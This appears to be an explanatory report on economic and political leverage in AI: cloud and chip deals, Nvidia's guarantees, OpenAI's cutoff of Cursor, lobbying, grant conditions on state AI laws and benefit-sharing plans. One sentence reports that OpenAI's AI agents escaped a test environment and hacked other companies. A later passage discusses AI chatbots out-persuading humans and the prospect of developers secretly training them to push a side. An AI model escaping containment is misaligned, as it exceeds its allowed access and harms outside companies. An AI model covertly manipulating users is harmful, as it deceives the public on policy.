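| Microsoft's licence | Technology before AGI | Models and products to 2032, even after AGI | The same, but not exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | An independent panel checks OpenAI's claim | Payments no longer depend on it |
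| Revenue share for Microsoft | Yes | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI gained the freedom to deal with other cloud companies largely because it had found alternatives to Microsoft. In 2019, few investors would have paid for its computing. By late 2025, Oracle, Amazon and others were competing to supply it, and Microsoft could not build data centres fast enough to meet all of OpenAI's needs. In return for allowing this, Microsoft got a large stake in OpenAI and years of guaranteed access to its technology.

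OpenAI gave up a contract clause that let its board keep AGI from its largest investor, Microsoft. The clause was one of the few in any AI contract that would have reduced an investor's rights as the technology became more powerful. A declaration that OpenAI has built AGI would now change little between the two companies. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps some control over the company because it still appoints the directors.

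### Nvidia as investor and guarantor

Nvidia increasingly helps its customers get the money to buy its chips. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and newer developers such as Thinking Machines and Reflection. Its stakes in private companies were worth $65.5 billion in October, up from $22 billion in January (UA.News, *Nvidia’s private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion*).

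The investment bank Jefferies puts Nvidia's exposure at $61 billion in equity and $164.5 billion in guarantees and backstops. The equity figure is close to what Nvidia recently spent on shares but well below the $99 billion value of its holdings reported in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026). The figure for guarantees and backstops matches Nvidia's summer filing only if it combines the $108.5 billion of guarantees and $56 billion of other commitments reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. By late October the guarantees alone had grown to $118 billion.

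*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer) reports that in August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations at a data-centre complex in Ohio, and to invest $1.5 billion in the complex's developer, SoftBank's SB Energy. The guarantee for each of the nine buildings starts only when the building is ready for use, and the first should start in the financial year ending in January 2029. Nvidia's exposure then falls as OpenAI pays its rent over 20 years. *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Nvidia has not yet had to pay out under its guarantees. With some exceptions, the buildings will contain only Nvidia's equipment.

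A chip supplier can afford to guarantee customers that a bank would turn away. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and its tenant has a one-in-ten chance of failing, in which case the lender loses half its money. The expected loss is then 5. If 60 of the 100 goes on Nvidia's products, which have a gross margin of about 75 per cent, Nvidia makes a gross profit of 45 and can easily bear that loss. A bank would have to cover it from interest alone. In a slump, however, many tenants would fail together and chip sales would fall too, which is why James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, calls Nvidia "double exposed".

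Neoclouds, smaller firms that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power, depend most on this support. If Nvidia stopped acting as guarantor, "access to capital for a large number of neoclouds is going to disappear", said Marc Rowan, whose investment firm Apollo arranges such loans (a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*). Rowan stands to gain if Nvidia takes on more of the risk, but lenders have in fact been asking for larger guarantees. A neocloud that hopes for Nvidia's help with its next loan has a good reason not to fill its data centers with a competitor's chips, even if Nvidia never raises the issue.

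Nvidia also needs the neoclouds. Its largest customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales last quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Those customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all design their own AI chips. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) reports the view that financing smaller data-centre companies helps them compete with these giants. The financing also gives Nvidia buyers who "won't look to build competitive" chips, according to an analyst quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

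Developers with a choice of supplier can get better terms. In June 2026 Broadcom, which helps other companies design their own AI chips, guaranteed about 85 per cent of a $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic. It promised to make up the difference if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, set a 25 per cent limit on guarantees for a programme meant to raise $500 billion from investment firms. The firms have not committed any money, and nobody expects a first deal before 2027.

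Nvidia's shareholders have some leverage too. When the Journal reported that Nvidia might backstop $250 billion for the Ohio site, its shares fell 5 per cent the next day, and Nvidia halved its initial commitment to OpenAI.

### When developers cut off their customers

Developers have leverage over companies that build products on their models. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had just bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion, according to Shah and Kalia. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day and said Cursor would not get future models, including OpenAI's next flagship, Astra.

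Anthropic had acted faster in June 2025 against Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. It withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access.

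In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other places where it does not sell Claude, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the security services. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Later that month the US government adopted almost the same ownership test in its Affiliates Rule, which it suspended after the Busan meeting. Anthropic's rule was not part of a diplomatic bargain, and a subsidiary in Singapore could satisfy it only by finding new owners.

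Whether OpenAI wronged Cursor depends first on what Cursor could expect. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, but Cursor had accepted a contract that let OpenAI cancel after a change of control. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed. The cut-off left Cursor worse off but did not break any promise that OpenAI has acknowledged.

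It was not coercion on Nozick's definition, because OpenAI asked for nothing in return for continuing to supply its models. The clause is closer to a threat. A potential buyer of a company that depends on OpenAI's models knows that OpenAI may withdraw them, and will offer less or look elsewhere. OpenAI can therefore influence who buys its customers without saying anything, which matters a good deal when the likely buyers are its competitors.

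Cursor had reasonable alternatives when OpenAI decided to stop supplying it with models. It had 76 days before the cutoff and was already offering xAI's Grok 4.5 on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Musk replied that he couldn't care less. Losing access may matter more to someone who has built a business around one model than to Musk, who owns a rival model.

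OpenAI has a fairly strong case for refusing if its reasons are true. It says that Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms of service. A supplier need not trust such a customer with a more powerful model. But OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that developers can still use some OpenAI models in Cursor by entering their own access keys. If OpenAI's only worry was what SpaceX's software might do with its models, this exception leaves a considerable gap in its protection. OpenAI may have acted out of both distrust and competition, and its notice does not show which mattered more.

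Programmers who use Cursor bear most of the harm, as OpenAI acknowledges. They chose it partly because it offered several companies' models in one place, and they had no part in the dispute between its new owner and OpenAI. Most can change tools in a day or so, so the harm to each is small, but the market loses some of the neutral products that make it easy to switch between models.

### Rival models and shared suppliers

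*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) explains why a few companies may end up controlling AI models. Training a model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $5 a year to serve, a developer with 10 million customers needs $105 from each to cover its costs in the first year, while one with 100 million needs only $15. The same model can also write code, translate and answer medical questions, so a large developer can spread its costs over many markets.

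Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which one company operates at several steps of the supply chain. A cloud company that owns part of a developer may lower costs by designing chips and models together, but it also has a reason to charge other developers more or give them worse service.

They acknowledge that competition between models is fierce, and later evidence supports this. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Some of these may have been a company replacing its own model, so the lead may have passed between companies less often. The count is still evidence against the idea that one developer had already moved far ahead. Open models, which lag somewhat behind the leading ones, also put pressure on prices.

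The partnerships contributed to this rivalry. Anthropic, founded in 2021, could hardly have challenged OpenAI without money and computing power from Amazon and Google. By funding a second strong developer, the two companies gave every customer a better alternative when negotiating with OpenAI.

Competition between developers doesn't weaken their suppliers, and may strengthen them. Suppose three developers each spend 30 on computing from the same supplier for a chance to win a market worth 100. One wins and the other two lose their money, but the supplier collects 90 whoever wins. Each developer also knows that the supplier can sell to the other two, which improves the supplier's fallback, as in the bargaining example at the start. Nvidia can therefore remain dominant in AI chips even when the leading developer changes every few weeks.

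Suppliers can also own parts of several competitors. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Both investors already had a financial interest in OpenAI. An ordinary shareholder in two rivals might prefer them to compete less, but Nvidia also sells them chips and gains when they try to outspend each other, so it probably has little wish to see them slow down.

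The suppliers' position is less secure than it was in 2023. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft with each new agreement. These two can bargain because every cloud company wants their business. Small developers lack that bargaining power. Even the competing chips are mostly made by TSMC.

### What competition law can reach

Merger law covers purchases of companies and, in some countries, smaller stakes that bring influence. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had gained influence over the company in 2019 and had not since gained control of it. The authority had already closed its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another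 AI developer, as a merger, but cleared it. The authority imposed no conditions in any of these cases.

American law can apply to some of the terms that FTC staff described. In many cases it forbids one person from sitting on the boards of competing companies, and it can forbid exclusive contracts that shut competitors out of a large part of a market. One of the main statutes on exclusive dealing covers goods but not services, so it applies more easily to chips than to rented computing. The staff report was meant to help the agency apply such rules, but the law firm Troutman (2025) considered its significance uncertain because the Trump administration had prioritized AI innovation and American dominance over the concerns behind the study.

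Governments can also use competition law as leverage. In September 2025, during trade talks with Washington, China's market regulator said that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law over an old acquisition. According to the White House, China agreed in Busan the next month to end its investigations of American chip companies.

The fastest legal action so far came in December 2025, when Italy's competition authority, before finishing its investigation, ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Meta was vulnerable to such an order because so many Italians use WhatsApp that a chatbot company can't easily reach them another way.

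It would be much harder to stop OpenAI from cutting off Cursor, because several other developers sell comparable models and American courts rarely force a company to keep dealing with a competitor. Because of its share of the chip market, Nvidia would face far more legal risk if it refused to sell to a neocloud that had bought a rival's chips. But it could decline to guarantee the neocloud's next loan, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it did so as punishment rather than out of ordinary caution about a risky borrower. Competition law also can't do much about the political influence that such wealth can buy, which is the other half of Zingales's loop.

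## Lobbying, election money and conditional grants over AI laws

The main dispute over AI law in the United States is whether the states or the federal government should write it. California, New York, Illinois and other states have passed AI laws. The Trump administration and much of the industry want a single, lighter national standard that would override them. That would take an act of Congress, and a bipartisan draft had stalled by August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Both sides have tried to persuade legislators through public argument and to influence who gets elected by spending on elections. The administration has also threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws it dislikes.

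### The race with China as an argument

In a December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump wrote that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. He argued that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

The technology industry has argued since the mid-2010s that regulation would weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that this argument was used against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. Companies now also use it to ask for government help. OpenAI, for example, has argued that national security requires letting developers train models on copyrighted work. The largest developers benefit most from the argument, but it can also hurt the industry. Nvidia lost its Chinese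 sales because of chip controls that officials justified by citing the same rivalry.

Arguing that an AI law would let Chinese developers catch up is persuasion, because anyone can examine the reasons. The argument succeeds against a particular law only if the law would slow American developers noticeably, the delay would be long enough for Chinese developers to catch up, and losing the lead would do more harm than the law would prevent. A one-year ban on training new models might well meet the first two conditions, but a duty to publish safety tests probably would not meet the first. Chinese developers are also regulated, and have had to register public chatbots with their government since 2023.

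AI Now also reports that OpenAI has threatened to move its business abroad if the US government does not support it enough. In Nozick's terms, this is a warning if OpenAI would be better off abroad, and a threat if it would move just to punish legislators.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. A week earlier, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

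The signers have not yet asked anyone to slow down, and the race argument is much weaker against their request than against a slowdown by one country alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone held back. Having a rival then gives each side reason to avoid stopping first and to want an agreement that both can check. Defenders of the race argument can reply that nobody knows how to check such an agreement, and the signers would agree, since the tools they want do not exist.

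The companies that employ the signers may also gain from regulation. The economist Sebastien Laye points out in the Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* that the largest firms lobby for lighter rules but can also use strict ones to keep competitors out. An audit that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 50 per cent from one with $10 million.

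In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

### Rival committees in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, opposes separate state AI laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that it has one branch for Democrats, one for Republicans and a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Public First Action, created by two former members of Congress, one from each party, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Anthropic, which was fighting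 the Pentagon in court for much of the campaign, provided half of Public First Action's money.

The table's fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
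| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, before the last two races were called | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

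Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A donor who backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 38 winners even if the donations change no votes.

The contested races are more informative, but their results are mixed. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his Democratic primary in June although Public First outspent his opponents' ally by almost two to one. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future and a closely linked committee. Trump had won the state by 18 points. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, but Democrats did well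 almost everywhere that year.

Both networks put most of their money into primaries, where it probably has the most effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, ran 59 randomised experiments and found that an advertisement moved people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point on average. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections was zero, but they found signs of an effect in primaries, where voters can't choose by party.

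Research on legislators is similarly mixed. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* and found that contributions usually had no clear effect on how members voted. Money does seem to buy meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for a meeting. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the group said the people coming were donors. But these studies mostly concern contributions capped at a few thousand dollars, so they cannot show how a legislator reacts to seeing a group spend $8 million against a colleague. Spending records also would not reveal that a legislator had dropped a bill for fear of such spending.

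Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks the spending was meant to scare legislators, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. After November's election, legislators may fear voters more. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Some winning candidates Leading the Future supported also disagree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

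Blocking a law is still easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop new federal rules. They could also block the national standard that Leading the Future wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats in January. If neither side can get a law through Congress, state laws will remain in force.

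### AI systems as persuaders

If advertisements barely move voters, groups that spend money on elections may pay for conversations instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The table shows, in points on the scale, the human persuaders' effect relative to the control group and how much larger the AI models' effect was.

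| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when it had to write messages as short and as slowly as a debater's. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation at full speed, compared with 12 under these limits.

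In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased them by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

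A campaign that rents such a model would therefore gain less than the first table suggests. If 5 per cent of voters talk to its chatbot and each keeps a shift of 2 points, the average shift across all voters is 0.1 points. Holding the conversations just before the vote could increase the effect, but few people will argue with a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid.

A developer whose chatbot people already use does not have this difficulty. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and the developer decides which positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give developers influence even if every campaign had equal access to their models. The experiments show that users could not be relied on to notice. Participants were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of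 its claims were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The experiments do not show that any developer has used its model this way. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local campaigners who can't afford professionals, provided that developers let them use it.

### When paid persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion can become manipulation when the persuader hides something that would change how people judge the message. Payment alone does not make it manipulation, since a paid lobbyist can still give a senator accurate figures.

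*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots were less persuasive when they disclosed that they were trying to persuade, even though most of their claims were accurate. A developer that secretly trained its chatbot to favour one side of a debate over AI law would thus be relying on users not knowing about that training, which would be manipulation even if everything the chatbot wrote was true.

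The committees' advertisements are a less clear case. Leading the Future's first one praised a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, as a "Trump conservative" who would promote investment in the race against China, and did not mention AI directly. Voters could check whether Gober was a conservative, but they could not easily learn why AI investors had paid for the advertisement. Journalists can find the committees' donors in public filings, a safeguard that the non-profit's advertisements lack.

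Persuasion that relies on a large number of claims is harder to judge. An AI persuader that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes makes one about every 23 seconds. Each may be a good reason, but nobody can check them at that speed. A listener might come away better informed or overwhelmed. A persuader who wanted people to assess the claims would slow down or provide sources. Speeding up because people could not keep up would be manipulation.

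### Broadband money and state AI laws

Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with such laws become ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider whether to attach a similar condition to their own grants. A state that already had such a law could keep those grants by promising not to enforce it.

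The broadband money comes from a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021. About half will pay for building networks. The condition applies only to the remaining $21 billion or so, which states had hoped to spend on things like training and telehealth. Trump wrote that his administration had "saved" this money by cutting building costs.

The department missed its March deadline to say which states would lose money. An official said it was looking at only "a handful". *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in September the department released some of the leftover money for another round of building but put off the rule on AI laws. States were still waiting at the end of that month, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). The new round takes about nine months and began only in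 November, and the department wants a clearer idea of what the round will cost before it decides on the rest of the money. States may therefore have to wait until well into 2027.

The threat has had some effect without anyone carrying it out. In April 2026 Missouri legislators hesitated over a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm done by AI. One warned that it would "literally cost us $900 million", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana legislators withdrew or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House objected. Colorado has repealed the law that Trump singled out in the order, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, though the state may have had other reasons. Illinois, by contrast, went on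 to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

Vagueness makes the threat more effective. If Missouri's legislators think there is a one-in-five chance that their bill will end up on the list, they face an expected loss of $180 million for a law whose benefits are also uncertain. Until the department withholds money, a state has little to challenge in court.

### What the Supreme Court allows

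The US Supreme Court has a test for when a federal grant condition coerces a state. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 per cent of its budget. The Court held that Congress may attach conditions to grants if they serve the general welfare, are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and do not require anything unconstitutional. It added that pressure could turn into compulsion, but that the highway condition was only "relatively mild encouragement".

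In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found that Congress had passed that point. Congress had told states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which made up over 10 per cent of the average state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". The Court did not say where between the two cases the limit lies.

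Missouri's $900 million is 53 per cent of its $1.7 billion broadband allocation, far more than the 5 per cent in *Dole*. But the state spends roughly $50 billion a year, so it would lose about 1.8 per cent of one year's budget, and only once, whereas Medicaid money arrives every year. In 2012 the Court emphasised the share of a state's budget at stake. By that measure Missouri's case is much closer to *Dole* than to the 2012 Medicaid case, and a court would probably not find the broadband condition coercive on its size alone. That could change if several agencies added conditions to their own grants.

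The condition is more vulnerable on other grounds. It is hard to call it clear, because states joined the programme years before anyone mentioned AI laws and still don't know what "onerous" means. Its connection to broadband is also weak, which is presumably why the order requires the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. Above all, Congress set the conditions in both Supreme Court cases, but the president set this one. House Democrats call the plan "blatantly unlawful" in Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026), because it would withhold money that Congress had already granted.

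### The condition as a threat

The baseline depends on whose money this is. Congress created the programme for the states, and the department's own broadband chief has said that returning the money to the Treasury would take an act of Congress. Trump's word "saved" suggests a bonus that Washington may offer on new terms, but states could reasonably expect to receive the money, so the condition is a threat by either of Nozick's baselines.

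Missouri has a reasonable alternative, which is to pass its law, keep the $800 million for building networks and do without the rest. That would be unpleasant, since Missourians have already paid the federal taxes behind the grant and would have to pay again to replace the lost money, but it would not stop the state from governing. New Hampshire is more exposed, with $18.6 million for construction and nearly $200 million at risk.

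The federal government has a fair interest in state AI laws, because a large state's law can affect products sold in the other forty-nine. If Congress passed a national standard, few would question its right to override state laws. The administration is instead using money to get states to give up laws that Congress has so far left in place. On Wertheimer's account, the demand could therefore be wrongful, but the condition would not be coercive if Missouri can reasonably refuse it. On Zimmerman's, the answer would depend on whether the federal government had closed off other ways to pay for the same services, and it has not.

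When federal grants depend on a state's AI laws, the people who would lose most don't make the decision. Rural patients who need telehealth could go without it because of an AI law passed mainly by legislators from cities. If the state gives in, the people the law would have protected lose instead. In Missouri, that means anyone harmed by an AI system when nobody is clearly liable. AI companies gain without having to persuade any legislators. A few officials in Washington, who have not had to publish their reasons, make decisions that fifty legislatures could have made separately.

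In November, California accepted its money from the same broadband programme but disputed a different set of the administration's conditions, saying that it still wanted to enforce its own rules on internet and telephone companies, as Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. A state with a contested AI law could do the same, and Washington would then have to decide whether to stop the payments and defend the condition in court.

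## Proposals to share AI's benefits in return for restraint

In most of the disputes so far, the stronger party tried to get its way by withholding something. A country or company that leads in AI could instead offer money, medicines or access to its models to others that agree to stop racing it, keep dangerous systems from spreading or accept common safety rules. Supporters of such benefit sharing hope it would cost less than a race and carry less risk than a war. But the others would have to give something up now for rewards that come later, when the leader may be too strong for anyone to make it deliver them.

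What a country leading in AI shares affects how much other countries have to trust it. A malaria vaccine makes the recipient healthier, but no better able to resist the supplier. Receiving a model's files, or a veto over the next big training run, gives it some power of its own. Small countries might accept vaccines alone. Because the leading country can stop sending them, a government asked to close its own advanced AI programme would probably also want the files or the veto.

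### The coalition strategy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the best-known plan of this kind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, often called the entente, would gain a lead in AI by expanding quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. In a passage quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), the coalition would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer AI's benefits, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support. This would isolate its adversaries until it was in their interest to stop competing, take the benefits and "not fight a superior foe".

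Amodei compared the offer to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

Corr, who supports the strategy, suggests that the democracies might offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it ended its aggression towards its neighbours. In Corr's account, AI would then help Chinese citizens get round censorship and build a movement for democracy. But the proposal is public, and if China's leaders expect the deal to end in their own loss of power, they have little reason to accept even a generous initial offer.

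Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave a more detailed version in June 2026. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other, coordinate their safety rules and make it easier to approve AI-designed drugs across borders. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards, ideally the whole world, while making "the costs of remaining outside it clear". US agreements with the Gulf states already exchange chips for promises, but the coalition would have common standards.

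Amodei's 2026 version sets more conditions for autocracies than his 2024 version, which offered them the benefits if they gave up the competition. They would now also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards, which for some governments would mean giving up a tool they use to rule. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, although the same essay calls for mandatory safety tests that would also bind Anthropic.

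### One project in place of several

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier models together. They would begin with a pilot project and order the next generation of chips for it in advance. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

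Belfield would not ban companies from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the joint project. Licensed companies would get those chips once the project had moved on to the next generation. A developer outside the project would have to train smaller models or build on the project's models. Members would access the finished models online or through licensed organisations in their own countries.

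China and other adversaries would get no such access, because Belfield considers the risk of theft too great. They would get reassurance instead, such as edited safety assessments and perhaps inspections. He argues that a project with many partners would also find it harder to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack.

Belfield acknowledges that absorbing the other projects would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He argues that rising costs are already pushing out all but a few giant companies, and that the realistic alternatives are a project run by one of those companies or by one government. He ranks the allied project against these two on seven criteria, placing it first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled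 debate.

Congress, the courts and the allies would have to restrain the project. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, with allies free to object or leave. But once the project has first claim on the best chips, an ally that leaves will struggle to train a comparable model elsewhere. The allies have the most leverage before they join, when the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could still threaten to supply a project that excludes the United States.

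OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a simpler plan for merging two projects. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would ask for no payment, but it would decide whether a competitor qualified. It has since taken on large obligations to investors and cloud companies, which it might be unable to meet if it stopped competing.

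### Why teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the race that such plans are meant to prevent. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

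A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of finishing first by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

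s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because differences in skill then matter more than skipped precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
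|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

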